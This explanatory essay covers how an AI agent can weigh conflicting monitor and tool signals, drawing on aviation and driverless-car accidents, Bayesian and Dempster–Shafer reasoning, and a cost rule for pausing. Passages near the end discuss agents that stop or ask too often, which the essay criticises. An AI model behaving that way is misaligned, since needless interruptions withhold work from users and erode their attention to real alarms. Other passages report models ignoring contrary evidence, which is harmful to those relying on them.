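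Teams of AI agents can run into a similar problem. Suppose one helper tells the coordinating agent that the tests passed, and a second says the first told it the tests failed. Asking both to repeat themselves won't show which report is true. The coordinator should read the test output in a log that the surrounding software writes and neither helper can edit, which is the closest thing to a signed message.

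### An aircraft that ignored its second sensor

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose that measures this angle, and software called MCAS that pushes the nose down when the angle is high. In the original design, MCAS used one sensor's reading without comparing it with the other's.

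FAA (2020) explains that a unit on board the aircraft monitored each sensor's electrical circuit and marked a reading as valid if the circuit was sound. A bent or badly calibrated sensor has a sound circuit, so the aircraft's computers received what the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair had left one of its sensors miscalibrated, by 21 degrees according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. When the pilots countered it with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they let go. On March 10, 2019, false data from a single sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

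The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2015 Boeing engineers had questioned the reliance on one sensor. Their colleagues did not investigate the concern thoroughly, and Boeing did not tell the FAA about it.

The redesigned software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The error on the Lion Air aircraft was nearly four times as large, so even a fairly crude comparison would have caught it.

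When the two sensor readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the software uses a form of mid-value selection, which picks the middle value from the two readings and its own previous output. If the previous output was 5 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 9, the output stays at 5. This reduces the effect of a sensor that swings back and forth by a few degrees.

The aircraft was also supposed to show its pilots the message AOA DISAGREE when the sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The software had mistakenly tied this message to an optional gauge, so it did not work on aircraft without one. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019) reports that only about a fifth of buyers had chosen the gauge, and that neither aircraft that crashed had a working alert. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that the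 alert wasn't necessary for safety, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA.

According to FlightGlobal, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had information that Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to repair the alert and sped up the work only after the Lion Air crash. The head of the FAA at the time agreed that safety rules didn't require the alert. But in a letter quoted in the committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, he said that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

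Boeing was partly right, because the message only informed the pilots and would not have stopped MCAS. But a pilot who believed the alert was working could reasonably conclude from not seeing it that the sensors agreed, much as FirstEnergy's operators trusted the silence of their alarms.

The alert has worked with or without the gauge since the 2020 redesign. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes a further change, which adds a third source of angle-of-attack data. The software can detect a conflict between two sources and switch MCAS off, but a third can help show which sensor is wrong. Under the deadlines in the Federal Register (2025), new MAX aircraft must have the system one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, the largest model, and aircraft already flying must have it within three years. Choi (2026), in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease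 pilot workload*, reported that the system had passed all its certification tests, and in July 2026 Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) announced the end of the 737-10's planned test flights.

### Checking results that are mostly text

A software agent seldom has a second sensor or a known standard deviation for the text it reads. But some of that text has a regular structure, so a program can learn what it normally looks like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built and tested such a program.

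The program learns a "contract" for each tool, a list of properties that the tool's results had in every example where the tool was working. A contract can require that certain fields are present, that a temperature is a number, that a price is above zero, or that a result repeats the flight number the agent asked about. It can also limit a field such as currency to values seen before, require that one date does not come before another, or require that two numbers keep a fixed linear relation. The linear relation check is close to a residual test with almost no allowance for noise.

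The program accepts a rule only if it held in every example, and some kinds of rule require a minimum number of examples. A rule that a value is always positive, for instance, needs at least three. From 400 fault-free tasks, the program learned 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a language model. When a result breaks a rule, the program passes the result on unchanged and attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the note.

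Panthi and Abdelfattah first tried this on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools return wrong results without an error message. Four models each attempted 80 tasks with and without the notes. Completed tasks rose from 35 of 320 (10.9%) without the notes to 90 (28.1%) with them. All the agents had already been told to consider whether returned data was coherent. The benefit remained for the two models that repeated the test with extra time to reason.

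Most of the measured benefit came from the list of other tools. In a follow-up with two models, agents completed 29 of 114 tasks without any notes, 30 when every result carried a general warning that it might be unreliable, and 43 when the warning came with the list. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the warning alone, and a warning on every result doesn't help an agent find the bad one. Still, an agent that has noticed a conflict also needs a way to get better information.

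In an audit on ToolMaze, the contracts caught 79.6% of the hidden faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good results. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 tool calls would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. False alarms can do harm. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran 114 tasks with no faults, the notes were associated with five extra successes and five extra failures.

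The 79.6% may overstate detection, because the benchmark's faults could happen to suit the rules. For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah took eight types of fault from a published study of failures in a working agent system. Whoever wrote the faults had not seen the kinds of rules the contracts used. Detection fell to 35 of 76 faults (46.1%) in runs with one model and 34 of 75 (45.3%) with another.

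The average combines very different results for different types of fault. In the first model's runs, the contracts caught 25 of 30 faults (83%) that showed up in structured values, such as a number in a field meant for something else, but only 6 of 27 (22%) in which the damage was inside plausible text. They caught 3 of 10 cases in which an error page replaced the real content, 1 of 9 in which one reference number replaced another, and none of the 8 in which the result was cut short. Singh and colleagues also found cut-off results among the silent failures in scientific databases, so this gap matters outside the experiment.

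The notes didn't change how many tasks the agents completed in this harder test. About two-thirds of the tasks succeeded even without them, which left less room for improvement. But the fault could do harm even when the task succeeded. Without the notes, a corrupted value turned up in a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of the 122 runs where the researchers could trace it. Of those 27 runs, 17 still passed, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have missed the corruption in them.

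Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the contracts on ordinary data, using 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. They learned the rules from some of the responses and checked the others against them. The contracts flagged 0.80% of the responses tested. Nobody checked every flag, so the 0.80% is neither a fault rate nor a false-alarm rate. More than 60% of the broken rules concerned an unexpected field, which is often harmless. But some flags were clearly right. One airport tool had returned the message "invalid ident" inside a response marked as successful, and a cryptocurrency tool had returned nothing where the data should have been.

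Learned rules are useful for catching the faults they can express. They take little compute, they apply in the same way to every result, and a developer can measure how often they are wrong. But they check only the form of a result and relations that always hold, so a well-written summary of the wrong company's accounts can pass all of them.

The agent has information that the contracts lack. It knows what it asked for and why, so it can see that the accounts belong to another company. It can also predict a result before it calls a tool. For example, a shop with 40,000 customers should have at least 40,000 rows in its customer table. The agent can compare the result with this prediction, which serves the same purpose as the 1,000 m in the altitude example. Predicting beforehand helps because almost any number can seem reasonable after the agent has seen it.

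This kind of judgement has no known false-alarm rate, and agents sometimes see contrary evidence and ignore it, as experiments in a later section show. So the agent should test its suspicion with an exact check where possible. If it suspects that it has the wrong company's accounts, it can compare the registration number in the file with the one in the request.

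## Working out which signal to believe

When an agent notices a conflict and no exact check is available, it has to judge how much weight to give each signal. The standard method is Bayes' rule. An agent seldom has all the numbers the rule needs, but working through an invented case shows which facts about a monitor matter.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of failure are the probability that the copy failed divided by the probability that it is sound. If 2% of copies fail, the odds are 2/98, or about 0.02. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the copy failed, divided by how probable it is if the copy is sound. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

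odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 makes an observation contrary evidence, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes it irrelevant.

Suppose the copying tool reports success for 98% of sound copies and for 30% of failed ones. Suppose also that a size gap like the agent's 20 gigabytes appears in 90% of failed copies and in 3% of sound ones, where it has a harmless cause such as better compression. The agent has seen both the success message and the gap:

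(2/98) × (0.30/0.98) × (0.90/0.03) ≈ 0.187

Odds of 0.187 correspond to a probability of 0.187/1.187, or about 16%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 10,000 copies, 200 fail. The tool reports success for 60 of those, and 54 of the 60 also show the gap. Of the 9,800 sound copies, 9,604 get a success message, and about 288 of these show the gap. The agent's copy is one of about 342 that have both a success message and the gap, and 54 of those, or about 16%, fail.

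So the copy is probably fine, but the chance of a failure is now 16%, about 25 times the 0.6% it was after the success message alone. Whether that justifies stopping depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the next section covers.

The value of a normal reading depends mostly on the miss rate:

| Share of failed copies for which the tool reports success | Likelihood ratio of a success message | Chance of failure, given the message and the gap |
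|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 6% |
| 30% | 0.31 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 27% |
| 98% | 1.00 | 38% |

In the last row, the tool reports success equally often for good and bad copies, so the agent is left with the 38% it would have reached from the gap alone. A health check that tests only whether the database accepts connections is close to this case. False alarms affect the reliability of an all-clear much less than missed faults do. If the tool wrongly reported a fault for 20% of good copies instead of 2%, the 16% would rise only to 19%.

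Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among failed copies, the tool's misses are unrelated to the size of the gap. That may be wrong, because a tool might catch large failures and miss small ones, which leave smaller gaps. If only half of the missed failures left a gap this big, the chance of failure would be about 9%.

The agent also has to apply the rule to the fact that it received a message, not just to what the message says. The statistician Glenn Shafer illustrates the difference in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and Art considers each equally likely. The guard isn't allowed to tell Art his own fate but agrees to name another prisoner who will go free, and names Carl. If Art reasons from "Carl will go free", his own risk seems to rise from a third to a half. It would also have risen to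 a half if the guard had named Bob, so just asking the question would have made Art's prospects worse, which is absurd.

Art's evidence is that the guard named Carl. The guard was certain to name Carl if Bob is to die, but could have named either Bob or Carl if Art is to die. If the guard picks at random in that case, Art's risk of dying stays at one third. But Art may have no idea how the guard picks, and Shafer says that Art then has no good Bayesian argument. Similarly, an agent that reads "copy completed" needs to know under what conditions the tool prints those words.

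Some messages are much harder to produce by mistake than others. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) derive how far a rational reader should move towards a source's answer, given how often the source is right and how likely it would be to give that particular answer if it were wrong. A broken copying tool may well print "success" every time, but if the agent already knows the correct number is 41,327, the tool will rarely print "41,327 customers" by accident. The specific figure is therefore far better evidence that the copy worked, unless the tool took it from the old database.

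### When several monitors agree

Suppose a dashboard and a job log also show the copy as successful, and each has the same error rates as the copying tool. The agent sees the same three results whether or not the monitors err independently. If they do, the agent multiplies the odds of failure by 0.31 twice more, and the chance of failure falls from 16% to about 1.7%. If the dashboard and the log only repeat the copying tool's status, they add no evidence and the chance stays at 16%.

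Many real cases lie in between. Suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause that makes all three wrong together, and the other half are independent. The chance of failure is then about 9%. More monitors of the same kind would hardly help, and even a hundred couldn't bring that chance below 8%, because the shared cause would make them all miss 15% of failed copies.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence repeated reports provide in a simple artificial world. Two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. When the errors within a source were independent, three agreeing reports counted as three. When the correlation between errors was 0.3, the three reports counted as 1.7 independent reports. They counted as 1.27 at a correlation of 0.6 and as one at a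 correlation of 1.

Developers sometimes tell models to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models after giving them the error rates and the correlation. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their probability estimates had a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. Without the instruction, their estimates were almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A fixed rule against double counting can discard good evidence, so an agent does better to ask whether the reports would be wrong in the same cases.

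The problem is serious when the monitors are themselves language models. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. By the formula, an average correlation of only about 0.2 between judges is enough to produce that result, and at 0.2 a panel of any size is worth less than five independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones.

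Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. So if an agent asks a second copy of itself to check its work, the copy is free of whatever misled the agent earlier in the session, but it has the same training and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

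### Dempster–Shafer theory and the two doctors

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and an agent may not know how often copies fail. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Shafer built in the 1970s from Arthur Dempster's work, allows a source to leave some of its belief uncommitted. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for practitioners. Each source divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. Mass on the set "failed or sound" expresses ignorance. The belief in a failure is the mass that supports failure specifically, and the plausibility of a failure is all the mass that doesn't rule it out. These serve as lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure.

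Suppose the agent judges that the size gap puts 0.6 on "failed" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while the success message puts 0.7 on "sound" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever both allow:

| | Message: sound (0.7) | Message: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: failed (0.6) | Contradiction, 0.42 | Failed, 0.18 |
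| Gap: uncommitted (0.4) | Sound, 0.28 | Uncommitted, 0.12 |

The rule then discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.58 so that it adds up to 1. "Failed" gets 0.31, "sound" gets 0.48, and 0.21 stays uncommitted, so the chance of failure is between 31% and 52%. These figures are much higher than 16% mainly because they leave out the 2% base rate of failed copies, which an agent should use if it knows it.

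Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the step in Dempster's rule that discards contradiction. *Zadeh Example* works through his case, in which one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is contradiction. Dempster's rule discards it and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

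Much of the trouble arises because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis zero probability, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Skau and colleagues point out that multiplying ordinary probabilities has the same effect. If each doctor had given the other's diagnosis one chance in a thousand, the tumour would come out at about 5% and the other two diagnoses at about 48% each.

In a related reply in 2005, Rolf Haenni argued that Zadeh had set up the problem wrongly. In *Zadeh Example*'s version of this reply, each doctor considered only two diseases, so a missing disease is one the doctor didn't assess. The combined result then puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", and the tumour's plausibility is only about 2%. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a different problem from Zadeh's. That is a fair point about the original example, but Haenni's change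 is useful in practice. A health check that never looks at the records can't show whether they are complete, so an agent shouldn't count it as evidence for "sound".

Another reply is discounting, in which the agent multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and moves the remainder to "uncommitted". If both doctors are 90% reliable, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%, with 5% uncommitted. But the agent needs to know the reliability, and Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, notes that in many applications nobody can learn it from data. He suggests estimating it from how much a source disagrees with the others. This would be risky for an agent, because if two of three airspeed probes iced over and agreed with each other, it would discount the working one.

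Philippe Smets proposed a version of the rule that keeps the conflict visible by not rescaling. The doctors' result then shows 0.9999 for contradiction and 0.0001 for a tumour, so anyone reading it would see that at least one doctor is badly wrong or that they examined different patients. Martin warns that the number isn't a clean measure of disagreement, because even identical opinions can conflict by this arithmetic. Two sources that both put 0.5 on "failed" and 0.5 on "sound", for example, produce a contradiction of 0.5. Even so, an agent helps a user more by reporting that "the tool reports success but a quarter of the data seems to be missing" than by giving a single verdict.

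Some critics would replace the rule altogether. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, built the two opinions into an electronic circuit, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. With both halves switched on, the currents divided 45% to meningitis, 45% to concussion and 10% to the tumour, and they concluded that nature doesn't follow Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because currents in such a circuit add up and the result was bound to be close to an average. Averaging also has the serious drawback that it doesn't increase confidence when independent sources agree. If two doctors are each 90% sure of meningitis, their average is 90%, which is correct if one merely copied the other but too low if they judged independently.

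So the choice of rule again depends on whether the sources are independent. Dempster's rule requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", a condition from the original book that Shafer (2016) repeats in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*. Critics complained that the theory gave no test for whether evidence meets this condition. Shafer answers that Bayesians have to make the same judgement, and that their mathematics doesn't settle it either.

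### What the calculation leaves out

Few developers know their monitors' miss rates. A team that had seen ten failed copies, three of which the tool had missed, would estimate a miss rate of 30%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of failure in the agent's case between about 4% and 29%. The team's records probably also understate the miss rate, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

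The estimate of how often sound copies have a size gap matters even more. PostgreSQL databases often shrink when copied, as the cases from the project's mailing lists showed. If 30% of sound copies had such a gap instead of 3%, the chance of failure would fall from 16% to 1.8%. An agent that assumed 3% from a general impression of databases could be wrong by a factor of ten and have no sign of the error.

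Shao and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic isn't the main obstacle for strong models, since two of them were almost exactly right when they had all the numbers. Models do worse when they have to weigh the evidence themselves. Across more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight models gave their existing view after seeing an outside answer. Under Bayes' rule the weight is 1, but on arithmetic questions it was between 0.20 and 0.65. If an agent gave its starting odds a weight of 0.4 in the database case, it would treat the 2% risk as if it were 17% and end up at 66% instead of 16%. The study didn't include databases, but this illustration shows how an agent can overreact to whatever it read last, including a false success message.

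Kawada and Kellis also found that a model may not act on its own verdict. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still used that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when a source supplied it. The models were more easily persuaded by wrong answers they were already inclined to give, so an agent and a tool with the same weakness can reinforce each other's errors. Claude models can also judge the same evidence differently in and out of context, as a later section describes.

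Some faults aren't on the agent's list. In *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, which deals with cyber-security sensors, El-Mahassni (2019) makes the choice of rule depend on whether the analyst can assume that all possible outcomes are known. Suppose the agent finds more customers in the new database than in the old one. It might estimate the chance of this as 1 in 1,000 if the copy is sound and 1 in 10,000 if it failed. Bayes' rule then treats the finding as ten-to-one evidence that the copy is sound. But the agent never considered a more likely explanation, which is that another program is already writing to the new database. The ratio doesn't show how badly both listed explanations fit, much as the result of Dempster's rule doesn't show that the doctors disagree. When every explanation on the list makes an observation very improbable, the agent should look for one that isn't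 on it.

### The case for trusting the monitor

The copying tool was designed to copy databases, and thousands of people may have used it. The agent's expectation that both databases would be about 80 gigabytes was an untested guess. If that is the only evidence against the tool, the agent can reasonably give the tool the benefit of the doubt.

Long tasks also produce many oddities. Suppose an agent reads 50 unrelated outputs during a migration, and each looks strange in 3% of sound migrations. At least one will look strange in 78% of sound migrations, so an agent that stopped for every oddity would interrupt most of its sound jobs. Seeing at least one oddity has a likelihood ratio for failure of at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3, even if every failed migration produces one. Together with the success message, that puts the chance of failure below 1%.

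This argument is weaker against the size gap, because a size comparison bears directly on whether the records arrived, and a careful administrator would check it every time. The 3% then applies to that comparison alone, regardless of the other 49 outputs. The argument is much stronger against a strange timestamp in an unrelated log, which the agent noticed only because it was strange. The monitor's good track record also shows only that it is reliable on the question its designers had in mind.

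### Questions that can replace the numbers

An agent without reliable figures can still ask what each signal measures. In the database case it has a success message, a health check and a size listing, and none of them measures whether every customer's record is in the new database.

The agent can then ask whether the signal would look different if the fault were present, which is a rough version of the likelihood ratio. The health check would still pass with half the customers missing, so the agent should ignore it here. The copying tool might have reported an error if customers were missing, so its message is some evidence. Missing customers would probably produce the gap, but old dead rows could too.

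The most useful step is to look for a check that shares nothing with the doubtful monitor. The agent could count the rows in each table directly, after confirming which server each connection leads to. If the counts match for 99% of sound copies and 1% of failed ones, a match would cut the chance of failure from 16% to 0.2%, and a mismatch would raise it to 95%. Two more independent all-clear reports, each as reliable as the original, would cut the chance from 16% to only 1.7%.

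An independent check on a language model's judgement usually requires something other than another language model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* describes a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo in which five models vote. When they split three to two, so that a single vote could change the result, the system calls a symbolic verifier, a program that works by formal logic and doesn't share the models' training.

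When every available check depends on the copying tool, there is still about a one-in-six chance that the copy failed, no matter how many of those checks pass.

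## Choosing an action before the conflict is resolved

The right action depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, as well as on the probabilities. A one-in-six chance of a bad copy hardly matters for a test database that anyone can rebuild in a minute, but it matters a great deal if the agent is about to delete what may be the only complete set of customer records.

### When a pause is worth its cost

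Let p be the chance that the copy failed, L the loss if the agent deletes the old database after a failed copy, and C the cost of pausing. Deleting now has an expected loss of p × L. Pausing costs C whether or not the copy failed, but it prevents the loss if someone then finds the failure. So the agent should pause when

p × L > C

which is the same as L / C > 1 / p. After the success message and the size gap, p is 16%, and a pause is justified once the loss is more than about 6 times the cost of the delay. If the dashboard and the job log also reported success, and their errors were independent, p would be 1.7% and the loss would have to be more than about 58 times the cost.

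Suppose a day's delay costs the company $1,000 because it needs the old server's disk space, and losing a quarter of the records would cost $100,000. Before the agent saw the gap, the chance of failure was about 0.6% and the expected loss from deleting was about $620, so deleting was reasonable. After the agent saw the gap, the expected loss rose to about $15,800, so it should pause, even though the copy is probably still fine.

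The agent seldom knows p precisely, but it often doesn't need to. For the previous section's range of about 4% to 29%, the threshold for pausing is a loss between about 3 and 25 times as bad as the delay. Here the loss is 100 times as bad, so the agent should pause for any p in that range. It doesn't need to value the records exactly either, as long as it can judge that losing them is more than 25 times as bad as waiting a day.

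The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $100,000 should count that loss as larger than its dollar value.

### What a check is worth

The agent can also count the rows in both databases before it decides. As in the previous section, suppose the counts match for 99% of sound copies and 1% of failed ones, and that the count costs $5. The agent deletes if the counts match and asks a person if they don't.

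| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $15,800 |
| Pause and ask a person | $1,000 |
| Count first, then delete or ask | about $330 |

The third figure has three parts. The count costs $5. A 16.5% chance of a mismatch, which leads to a $1,000 pause, adds $165. A 0.16% chance that the copy failed and the counts match anyway adds $158. Counting first therefore saves about $670 compared with asking straight away.

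A check has this kind of value only if its result could change what the agent does. After a match, the chance of failure is still 0.19%, so if a failure would do more than about 530 times as much harm as the delay, the agent should ask a person whether or not the count matches. The count would then be useful mainly as something to show that person. Checking the copying tool's status again has no value, however high the stakes, because the tool would only return the same status.

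### The options in order of cost

A conservative default is a cautious action an agent takes while a conflict is unresolved. The agent can choose from several, and most disrupt its work less than stopping would.

| Option | In the database case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent read-only check | Count the rows through a connection the agent has verified | Minutes, and some load on the server |
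| Only reversible steps | Rename the old database instead of deleting it | Disk space, and a later clean-up |
| Pause the affected action | Hold the deletion and carry on with unrelated work | Delay to whatever depends on the deletion |
| Ask a person | Report the gap and wait for a decision | Hours of delay and someone's attention |
| Undo | Send customers back to the old database | Possible loss of orders placed since the switch |
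| Stop altogether | Abandon the migration partway | Possibly some customers in each system |

The order can vary. Undoing a one-line edit from a minute ago is cheaper than asking anyone about it.

If the company can spare the disk space after all, renaming is the best choice. Keeping an 80-gigabyte database for a month might cost $10, which is worth paying to avoid a possible $100,000 loss even if the chance of failure is only 1 in 10,000. The agent should therefore use renaming routinely, even when every monitor agrees.

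A step is reversible only if the means of reversing it works. If an agent deletes the old database because its notes mention a backup, it is relying on another monitor. If the tool that copied the database also made the backup, the backup may be missing the same records.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leads to a harmless state. The air brakes on a train work this way: air pressure holds them off, so a burst hose applies them. This design requires a harmless state, which for a train is usually a standstill. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its control systems have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working through a fault.

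A driverless car is somewhere in between, since it can stop but may be in a bad place to do so. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, graded its cars' responses to their own faults and described the grades in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finishes its shift, and one with a tolerable fault finishes its trip and returns to base. With a worse fault, it pulls over. If the main driving system partly fails, a backup slows the car gradually and steers it away from places such as intersections. The car stops quickly in its lane only if the main system fails completely.

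In software work, the harm from stopping also depends on when the agent stops. An agent that stops halfway through editing a report does little harm, but if it stops after taking a shop's payment system offline for an upgrade, the shop can't sell anything until someone notices. Before starting a step like that, the agent should know which state it can safely leave the system in.

### An autopilot that handed over without an explanation

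Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals probably blocked the probes as the aircraft cruised at about 35,000 feet. It was night, the captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

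The speed on the left-hand display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent. They disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the control system as "reacting as designed".

The crew received no message that the speeds disagreed. The co-pilots were alerted only to the consequences, including an autopilot alarm, the change of control mode, and a message that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The procedure for unreliable airspeed involved setting the aircraft's pitch and thrust, so it didn't depend on the faulty readings. Both co-pilots noticed that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the procedure, and neither had practised it at high altitude.

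The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The icing had made each speed display wrong for about a minute at most. By the time the readings recovered, the climb had put the aircraft in far more danger than the ice had. BEA lists the lack of any clear indication that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent among the causes. It also lists the pilots' control inputs and gaps in their training, so a clearer display might not have saved the flight. In earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise, other crews hadn't carried out the emergency manoeuvre either. The designers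 had relied on pilots to diagnose the fault quickly, and there was already evidence that pilots often didn't.

An agent that stops when it meets a conflict repeats this handover, leaving a person with a half-finished job and a generic error. The person knows less about the situation than the agent and may have only minutes to catch up. Where it can, the agent should keep the system steady using signals that aren't in dispute, and begin its message to the person by describing the disagreement.

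### A car that pulled over after misreading a collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the crash, concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided this collision.

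The car's software then had to choose a response based on where the impact had occurred, which it determined from tracking data from the moment before. The lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, had detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but it chose its milder response for a side collision, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.

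The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

There was plenty of contrary evidence. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classed this as a fault in the car. Exponent found no broken sensor or other hardware failure that could have contributed. It also concluded that an attentive driver would have felt an impact and investigated before driving on.

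A good conservative default is tolerable under every explanation that the agent hasn't ruled out. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because it clears the lane, but the software chose this cautious manoeuvre using its incorrect estimate of the collision. Staying put would have blocked a lane for a while if the collision was a scrape, and would have avoided dragging anyone if it was frontal.

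An agent that suspects a bad copy might run the standard recovery script, which wipes the new database and copies everything again. That works if the new database isn't in use yet, but if customers have been placing orders in it since the morning, the script destroys those orders. Holding off on the deletion is safe in both cases.

### What too many stops cost

People who get many false alarms start to ignore alarms in general, which is known as alarm fatigue. On flight 447, the stall warning had already sounded twice, briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected. BEA found that nearly all crews who heard such short warnings in earlier incidents considered them irrelevant, and it concluded that the short warnings were likely to make the real one less credible. Noise may also have played a part, since a different alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

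An agent that asks too often can have this effect on the people it works for. Suppose 20 of 1,000 migrations fail. By the previous section's figures, an agent that asked about every strange-looking output would interrupt 78% of the sound migrations, or about 764, to catch the 20 failures. If it counted rows every time and asked only about mismatches, it would ask roughly 30 times, and roughly 20 of those would be real failures.

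The cost rule can include this effect. If q is the chance that the person finds the failure when asked, a pause prevents an expected loss of p × q × L instead of p × L. A person who has started approving requests without reading them might find only one failure in ten. In the 16% case, a pause is then justified only when the loss is more than about 63 times the cost of pausing, compared with about 6 times for a careful reader. Each unnecessary question therefore makes later questions less useful. A later section describes how training can also push agents towards asking too much.

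### Two mathematical models of caution

The cost rule needs a list of possible failures and a loss for each. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent meant to avoid disasters that nobody listed in advance. The agent holds many models of how the world might work and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

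With a 16% chance of a failed copy, an agent with β = 0.8 would consider only the model in which the copy is sound, and would delete. An agent with β = 0.95 would also consider the model in which the copy failed, and would hold off if deleting was worse in that case. Because the cutoff depends only on probability, the first agent would ignore a 16% chance of ruin, and the second would hold off over a 16% chance of a trivial loss. The cost rule is better for risks that people can list and whose losses they can estimate.

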